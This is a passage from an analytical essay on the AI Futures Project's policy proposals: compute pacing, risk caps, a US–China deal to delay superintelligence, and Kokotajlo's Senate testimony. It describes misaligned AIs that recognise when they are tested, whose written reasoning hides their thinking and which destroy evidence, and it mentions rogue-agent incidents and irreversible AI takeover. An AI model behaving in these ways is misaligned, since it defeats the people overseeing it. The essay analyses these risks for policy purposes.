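If AI improved slowly, a nine-month-old model would be almost as good as the latest one, and the rule would barely hinder companies. The authors hope this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that a fast takeoff is possible. The rule would also let the public use new models before companies used them for AI research, the reverse of what happens in AI 2027.

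Auditors would have to decide which uses of AI count as AI research. They would also need a way to date an AI that a company never stops training, as OpenBrain does with its models.

#### Limiting risk

To illustrate the risk cap, the AI Futures Project imagines that takeoff from an automated coder (AC) to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. In this example, the United States could reduce that chance to about 40% while staying ahead of China. For three frontier companies, the project calculates an average risk allowance of about 1% per company per month.

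At that rate, the three companies would reach a total risk of 40% in about 17 months. If pacing stretched takeoff to 30 months, the allowance would have to fall to about 0.6% to keep the total at 40%. The authors acknowledge that even 1% is an enormous risk to accept for something that could kill everyone.

Compute minimums produce most of their delay while AI is still relatively weak. A risk cap could save more of the delay for later, when AI is more dangerous and also more useful for safety research. It could also reward a company for withdrawing a misaligned AI or choosing a design that people can understand. But a risk cap depends on assessors' judgement, and companies would pressure them to give low estimates.

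#### When to start

The authors are confident that aggressive pacing should start by the time companies reach an AC. In August, their median forecasts for an AC ranged from 2027 to 2030, and they disagreed about whether to start aggressive pacing immediately. They all supported starting with a moderate trial, such as a 5–20% minimum for safety compute. They wrote that immediate aggressive pacing seemed good if an AC was very near. By that standard, their November forecast strengthens the case for starting it immediately.

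On the day of that forecast, the AI Futures Project also recommended verified disclosures of how companies divide their compute. Eight days later, it published a more concrete proposal for moving compute away from AI development.

Auditing is still far from what these rules require. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out* (2026) describes how four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to estimate how fast the company was progressing. Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence from their report, saying it could help competitors. The company has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access, but it can still decide how much outsiders see.

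### Whether China would take the lead

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China. It expects China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because Chinese companies learn from American models and algorithms. If China came close, the United States could speed up again.

The authors also argue that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments. Racing ahead could therefore give China a superhuman AI almost as soon as the United States had one. If companies improved their security during a slowdown, they might end up with a larger lead.

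ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar conclusion. It puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China couldn't follow American work so closely. Restricting American companies' compute would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it, partly because each further step in capability takes many times more compute. Losing a large share of compute therefore slows progress less than one might expect.

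By the same reasoning, if cutting compute barely hurts the American lead, it may also barely delay dangerous AI. The authors expect domestic pacing to gain at most about a year unless China also slows down, whereas an international deal could gain years or even decades.

### Kokotajlo's requests to the Senate

On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo made two requests to a Senate subcommittee investigating attacks by AI agents. He argued that if companies automated AI research, people would become like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, dependent on the AIs to explain what was happening.

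He also expected misaligned AIs to become harder to catch. They increasingly recognise when people are testing them, and their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are thinking. As they get better at hacking, they may also destroy evidence of their actions.

His first request was for much greater transparency. He said METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents involving groups of rogue agents, and had spent just six days on OpenAI's premises. His second was to move compute away from automating AI research, for example by cutting the share used for that work from about half to 10%. Companies could use the rest to serve customers, lower prices and study safety.

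He suggested judging the companies' promises by their results. If they were really pacing themselves, progress towards automated research would slow at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Outsiders could check this only with much better information, so the test depends on his first request.

The senators had other priorities. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted AI developers to pay for the harm their products cause. Several senators supported more public reporting of incidents, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. The senators were divided over whether slowing AI would give China the lead, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

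Liability could make companies more careful, but courts award damages after the harm is done. That would be too late in the case Kokotajlo fears most, an irreversible AI takeover.

### If the treaty collapses

A treaty could slow AI for several years and then fail, leaving both countries with far more chips than before. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant said the group already expects the treaty to break down eventually. On this reading, the delay is still worthwhile if alignment research moves faster than AI capabilities in the meantime.

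AI 2040 relies mainly on compute destruction to prevent a sudden race if the agreement collapses. For this to work, both governments would have to believe that the compute would be destroyed and that neither side had hidden a large stock of chips. If the governments had also held back easy improvements to algorithms for years, researchers might make them very quickly once the restrictions ended.

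Another participant preferred to restrict the supply of chips, which would slow the improvement of algorithms. They thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would leave fewer chips for a race, but countries would give up some of the economic growth in Plan A.

### Better algorithms on fewer chips

Some critics think Plan A relies too heavily on controlling large data centres. One commenter argued that researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that publishing all AI research would then spread the algorithm worldwide. The commenter wanted governments to restrict advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances and to place American and Chinese officials in each other's labs.

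One of the plan's authors replied that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. The author was open to stricter limits if there was enough political support and a way to reduce the harm. Another participant pointed out that hiding the discovery from the public wouldn't stop the two governments from using it. Each could secretly run superintelligent AIs while claiming to respect the deal.

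How serious this problem is depends on how quickly algorithms improve. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by members of a research group, argues that a pause enforced through chip production could last a decade or more, depending on gains in training efficiency. According to the article, anyone trying to go significantly beyond today's frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which would be hard to hide.

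Suppose such a project needs 300,000 chips today. After a decade, it would need only about five if training efficiency tripled every year, or about 5,200 if efficiency grew 50% a year. Progress might slow long before then, but the possibility of such gains is why a ten-year deal has to restrain algorithms as well as count chips. Plan A includes such restraints, but there is dispute over whether making research public would slow algorithmic progress enough.

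### Who would gain power

Plan A is meant to spread power more widely, but a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog doubted that politicians would allow this. The reader thought a government that believed superintelligence was coming would be more likely to take over the AI companies, especially if voters already disliked them.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues warn that regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. They support preparing for pacing but aren't certain that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. They would first define when automated research becomes dangerous, then encourage companies that reach that point to move resources to safer work.

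The domestic proposal raises some of these concerns too. A hostile government could use a risk cap to punish a company it disliked by choosing assessors who would exaggerate the danger. Requiring every company to reserve the same percentage of compute leaves less room for favouritism. Publishing research would help outsiders notice abuses in Plan A, but two governments would still be able to disable much of the world's computing capacity.

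### Political will

Semafor compared Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside politics and greed for the good of humanity. It suggested a more optimistic message about prosperity might win more support. Kokotajlo replied that his team had aimed for careful analysis rather than persuasion. He hoped people with better political judgement would turn the ideas into a more appealing plan.

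Domestic rules need fewer countries to agree, but they still need legal authority. The AI Futures Project wrote that the US government could require pacing immediately, with little setup time. A reader objected on the project's blog that no existing law explicitly covers compute allocations, frontier training runs or limits on capabilities, and that passing one would take too long. The project acknowledges that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress. If a bill introduced in August 2026 took as long as New York's RAISE Act to take effect, it would apply from June 2028, which is later than the team now expects a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

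The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported in mid-September that both parties were split and that no major bill was close to passing Congress before the midterm elections. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that emergency regulation would make the US lose the race to China, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent AI.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, though international restraint would remain especially difficult. According to Lawfare's announcement of an interview with him, Kokotajlo had already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt Plan A. The announcement gave no figures.

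## Whether later dates meant less urgency

As the AI 2027 team's forecasts moved to later dates during 2025, the team asked for more from governments and companies. It published its most ambitious request, a deal to delay superintelligence until 2040, after its forecasts had started moving earlier again, but it had begun work on the proposal before that shift.

| When | AGI medians (Kokotajlo, Lifland) | Main requests |
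|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028, 2031 | Public reports on companies' internal AIs, access for outside researchers, published safety cases |
| Autumn 2025 | 2030, 2035 | Similar transparency, independent audits and whistleblower protection; a guest post on the team's blog adds preparations for a deal with China |
| January 2026 | December 2030, January 2035 | Nothing new |
| Summer 2026 | Late 2028, about 2033 | The deal to delay superintelligence, and limits on American companies' AI research |

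### The requests of 2025

Kokotajlo set out his first detailed requests in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after achieving it. He expected them to hide AGI for longer, because they would fear a public backlash and faster competition. Only a few dozen people would then be checking whether the AIs were trustworthy. He wanted:

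- chief executives to promise publicly not to build AGI in secret
- companies to publish their best internal test results once their AIs reached certain scores
- at least 10,000 outside researchers to have monitored access to every model a company was still using internally
- companies to keep an up-to-date safety case online and let employees criticise it in public without permission

He had once opposed this kind of openness because he thought it would make rivals race harder. By 2025 he believed they would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China would learn the secrets by spying. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He was more confident in this reasoning than in any particular policy.

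None of these arguments depends on AGI arriving in a particular year. Kokotajlo drafted the post when his median was still 2027 and published it about a year later, after his median had moved to 2028. Under the reporting rule, companies would start publishing when their AIs reached a certain level, so slower progress would delay the reports without making the rule pointless.

A few months later, Lifland wrote more urgently in the AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027*. He warned that only two years might be left before "humanity's fate is sealed", though his own median was roughly 2032 and he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 15–20%. He advised readers who couldn't help yet to prepare for a later date.

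He hoped for much more than transparency. His list had governments spending tens of billions on preparing for AGI and regularly interviewing the companies' top researchers. Companies would hold back any AI whose safety case was too weak. He also hoped the United States and China would enforce a deal with inspectors and on-chip checks, and slow development if safety required it. The team's list already included the main idea of the 2026 proposal a year earlier.

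In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with two prominent critics, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Both sides wanted independent auditors to test AIs during and after training, legal protection for whistleblowers and safety researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They also wanted governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They hoped legislators would adopt such measures "regardless of the particular AI timeline that we may be in".

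That list was milder than Lifland's and didn't mention slowing AI down. But it contained only what both sides could accept, so it doesn't show that the AI 2027 team had lowered its demands.

Within weeks, *Early US policy priorities for AGI* made more demanding proposals. Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the research centre Constellation who worked closely with the team, wrote it as a guest post, and most of the team's staff tentatively agreed with it. It proposed a joint congressional committee with the power to subpoena lab leaders, a registry of AI chips, and equipment that would restrict data centres to running approved AIs. Marsh also wanted the government to start planning a deal with China as soon as possible. As a first step, the two countries would share information about their progress and check each other's large data centres, without limiting what either could build.

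Marsh argued that waiting would make any deal harder to check, because there would be more chips and China would make more of its own. Fitting the equipment would also take a few thousand trained installers and auditors. These are reasons to start early even if AGI is a decade away.

### The headlines of January 2026

After the team released its December 2025 model, several news outlets reported that Kokotajlo had moved his predicted date later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) presented the news as a reprieve. According to TechCentral.ie, the team now expected autonomous coding by AI in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034.

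The AI Futures Project replied that such coverage made other mistakes besides treating 2027 as a confident prediction. Some outlets compared the year the team had previously considered most likely with the new model's output at median settings, which made the change look larger than it was. Some also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although they were based on Lifland's estimates and labelled as such. The team switched the default to Kokotajlo's estimates to prevent further confusion.

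Kokotajlo's median AGI date had moved later by about two and a half years since publication, and Lifland's by about three and a half. The delay looks like seven years when the scenario's 2027 date for superintelligence is compared with the newer date of 2034.

The outlets were right about the direction of the change, however, and The Independent quoted Kokotajlo's statement that the team's timelines had been "longer than 2027 when we published". The team had also made the misreading easy by choosing the name "AI 2027", which Lifland told AXRP had helped focus readers on the date more than the team had expected. He still thought the scenario had correctly taught many people that AGI could arrive quickly. Only one publication replied to the team's complaints, and it denied that its article contained any error.

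The correction also restated the team's view, held since April 2025, that AGI and superintelligence might come soon, so people should prepare, and that nobody on the team could confidently name the year. It withdrew none of the earlier requests.

The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) summarises a discussion in which participants gave widely varying dates for AGI. Several of them noted that expert forecasts of AGI had moved earlier over time, which strengthened the case for early planning. Kokotajlo's median had moved later over the previous nine months, but it was still about 20 years earlier than the one he had held in early 2020.

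### What explains the larger requests of 2026

The AI Futures Project's policy requests don't seem to simply follow its dates. In April 2026, it announced that its medians had moved about a year and a half earlier, but it made no new policy request and mentioned that it was mostly working on its next big scenario.

That scenario became Plan A, which Alexander introduced as "a wish list" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Marsh's post had already used the name in late 2025, along with the alternative name "ten year takeoff", and promised a fuller plan within months. At that point the team's median dates were close to their latest. Axios reported in July 2026 that the team believed people could slow superintelligence but not prevent it.

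The team's view of alignment explains Plan A better than its forecast dates do. While writing AI 2027, the team tried to devise a slowdown ending that would succeed even if solving alignment took longer than two or three months. Lifland told AXRP that the team had trouble finding a realistic one because the geopolitical assumptions it needed were hard to justify. Kokotajlo called the published slowdown ending a "terrifying path" in an interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours.

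Rodriguez and Cox report that by the summer of 2026 he expected that people would not solve these problems in time. Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Someone who thinks alignment needs years of extra work will want those years whether superintelligence is expected in 2028 or 2035.

Outside events help explain the timing of the narrower requests. The domestic pacing rules came after the open letter from AI company employees, and Kokotajlo's Senate requests came after the attacks by AI agents.

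The dates did affect when the team wanted to start the harshest measures. In August, it was divided over whether to start aggressive pacing immediately. In November, as its forecasts moved to 2027, it quickly proposed moving compute out of AI development. Forecasts and events were both becoming more alarming that autumn, so it's unclear from this sequence how much each contributed. But the sequence is consistent with the team wanting preparation throughout and becoming more willing to restrict companies immediately as its forecast dates got closer.

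### How much a later date helps

eWeek's idea that slower progress buys time contains a real argument. If superintelligence is further away, governments can wait for better evidence before taking emergency measures. How far this reduces the danger depends on how long a policy takes to prepare and how fast takeoff is, as well as on the median date.

The following example is invented, and its numbers are not anyone's forecast. A government needs three years to prepare a policy, starts today, and has to finish before superintelligence. In every year until an automated coder (AC) arrives, the chance of its arriving is the same. Superintelligence then follows after a takeoff of fixed length. If the median date for the AC is m years away and takeoff lasts L years, the policy comes too late whenever the AC arrives within 3 − L years:

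chance of being too late = 1 − 2^(−(3 − L)/m)

| Length of takeoff | AC median three years away | AC median six years away |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 50% | 29% |
| 1 year | 37% | 21% |
| 2 years | 21% | 11% |

Moving the median from three years to six cuts the risk by a little under half. But if the government also learns that takeoff will last one year instead of two, the risk stays at 21%. If it learns that takeoff will be almost instantaneous, the risk rises to 29%, despite the later median.

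The government could also waste the extra time by delaying its preparations. If takeoff lasts a year and officials respond to the new median by starting three years later, the chance of being too late rises from 37% before the forecast changed to 44%. They might see new warning signs during the delay and start sooner, but preparation would still take three years from then.

The improvement would be larger if forecasters were surer of the date. With a six-year median and an 80% interval of roughly three to eleven years, the chance of an AC within three years would be only about 8%, instead of 29%. The AI 2027 team's intervals are much wider, so a later median leaves a substantial chance of an early arrival. In his AXRP interview, before the April 2026 update, Lifland said he thought Kokotajlo still put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 20%.

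However, later dates and slower takeoffs tend to go together in the team's December 2025 model, and both reduce the risk of acting too late. By that model's results, the danger had fallen by January 2026, and a government would have had a better case for holding off on costly restrictions, such as an immediate halt to frontier training. The case for delaying a chip registry or inspector training would have been much weaker, because both cost little by comparison and take a long time to set up.

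Lifland concentrated on fast takeoffs partly because he considered slower ones plausible but less pressing, since people could address them later.

### Preparing before anyone is certain

The team made its general case for early preparation in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Kapoor and Narayanan. Even if the crisis were 25 to 200 years away, it argued, people should take basic precautions now. It compared AI with problems that earlier generations had left to grow:

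- climate change, which countries could have limited by building more nuclear power decades ago
- the US federal debt
- bacteria that have become resistant to antibiotics
- expensive housing in cities that built too little

The team accepted that distant risks are harder to foresee and that precautions against them are less likely to work. It thought these problems reduced the value of preparing but did not eliminate it.

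The team's example of acting under uncertainty was the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In early March 2020, some people extrapolated from the virus's rapid spread in Wuhan. Others thought a global disaster was unlikely because it required too many unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread equally well in other countries. The team thought governments should have acted on their best guess instead of waiting for certainty that might come too late.

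The pandemic is a convenient example because everyone now knows the pessimists were right. The team anticipated this objection and mentioned the Halley's Comet scare of 1910 as a fear that came to nothing. It replied that it wanted only to weigh risks and benefits, as in any ordinary decision, and that great uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify acting as if there were none.

That reply is convincing for measures with small downsides, but it doesn't settle whether to adopt measures with large ones, because weighing risks against benefits requires at least a rough probability. The probability matters a great deal for a ten-year delay of superintelligence, which could also postpone medical and economic gains.

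### Whether revisions cost credibility

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that anyone can supply such a probability. In passages the AI Futures Project quotes, they argue that insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past cases and poker players can calculate odds from exact rules, but AI catastrophe has no useful set of past cases and no precise model, so estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would rather make society resilient to unexpected developments, and they warn that concentrating AI in fewer hands to contain a superintelligence could worsen other risks.

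The team replied that this standard would rule out much ordinary policy. Governments try to prevent nuclear war, for example, even though forecasts of it also rely on judgement. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more.

This shows that governments can act without precise probabilities, but it doesn't make the AI 2027 dates reliable. titotal, who found many of the flaws in the first coder forecast, objected that its sophisticated-looking graphs made weak modelling seem rigorous. That makes revisions especially damaging, since a reader who believed the date because of the model has good reason to trust the team less after learning that the model had bugs.

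Changing a forecast is reasonable when new evidence arrives, but a series of changes in the same direction would suggest that the forecaster kept reacting too little. In 2025 the team moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier, so its recent record doesn't show that pattern. Kokotajlo's AGI median has moved far less since late 2020 than Lifland's has.

The public may not make these distinctions. Someone who read in January 2026 that the danger had receded, and in November that it was a year away, could reasonably stop paying attention. It is unknown whether many people did. Senators still invited Kokotajlo to testify in September 2026, though by then they had a more immediate reason to hear from him because of rogue AI agents.

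The credibility problem is worst for requests that depend on a date. An immediate halt to frontier training is much harder to defend if superintelligence is 15 years away, and a government that had imposed one because of a 2027 forecast would struggle to persuade people a second time. A requirement to disclose internal capabilities carries less of this risk. Kapoor and Narayanan supported that kind of transparency even though they didn't believe the team's forecasts.
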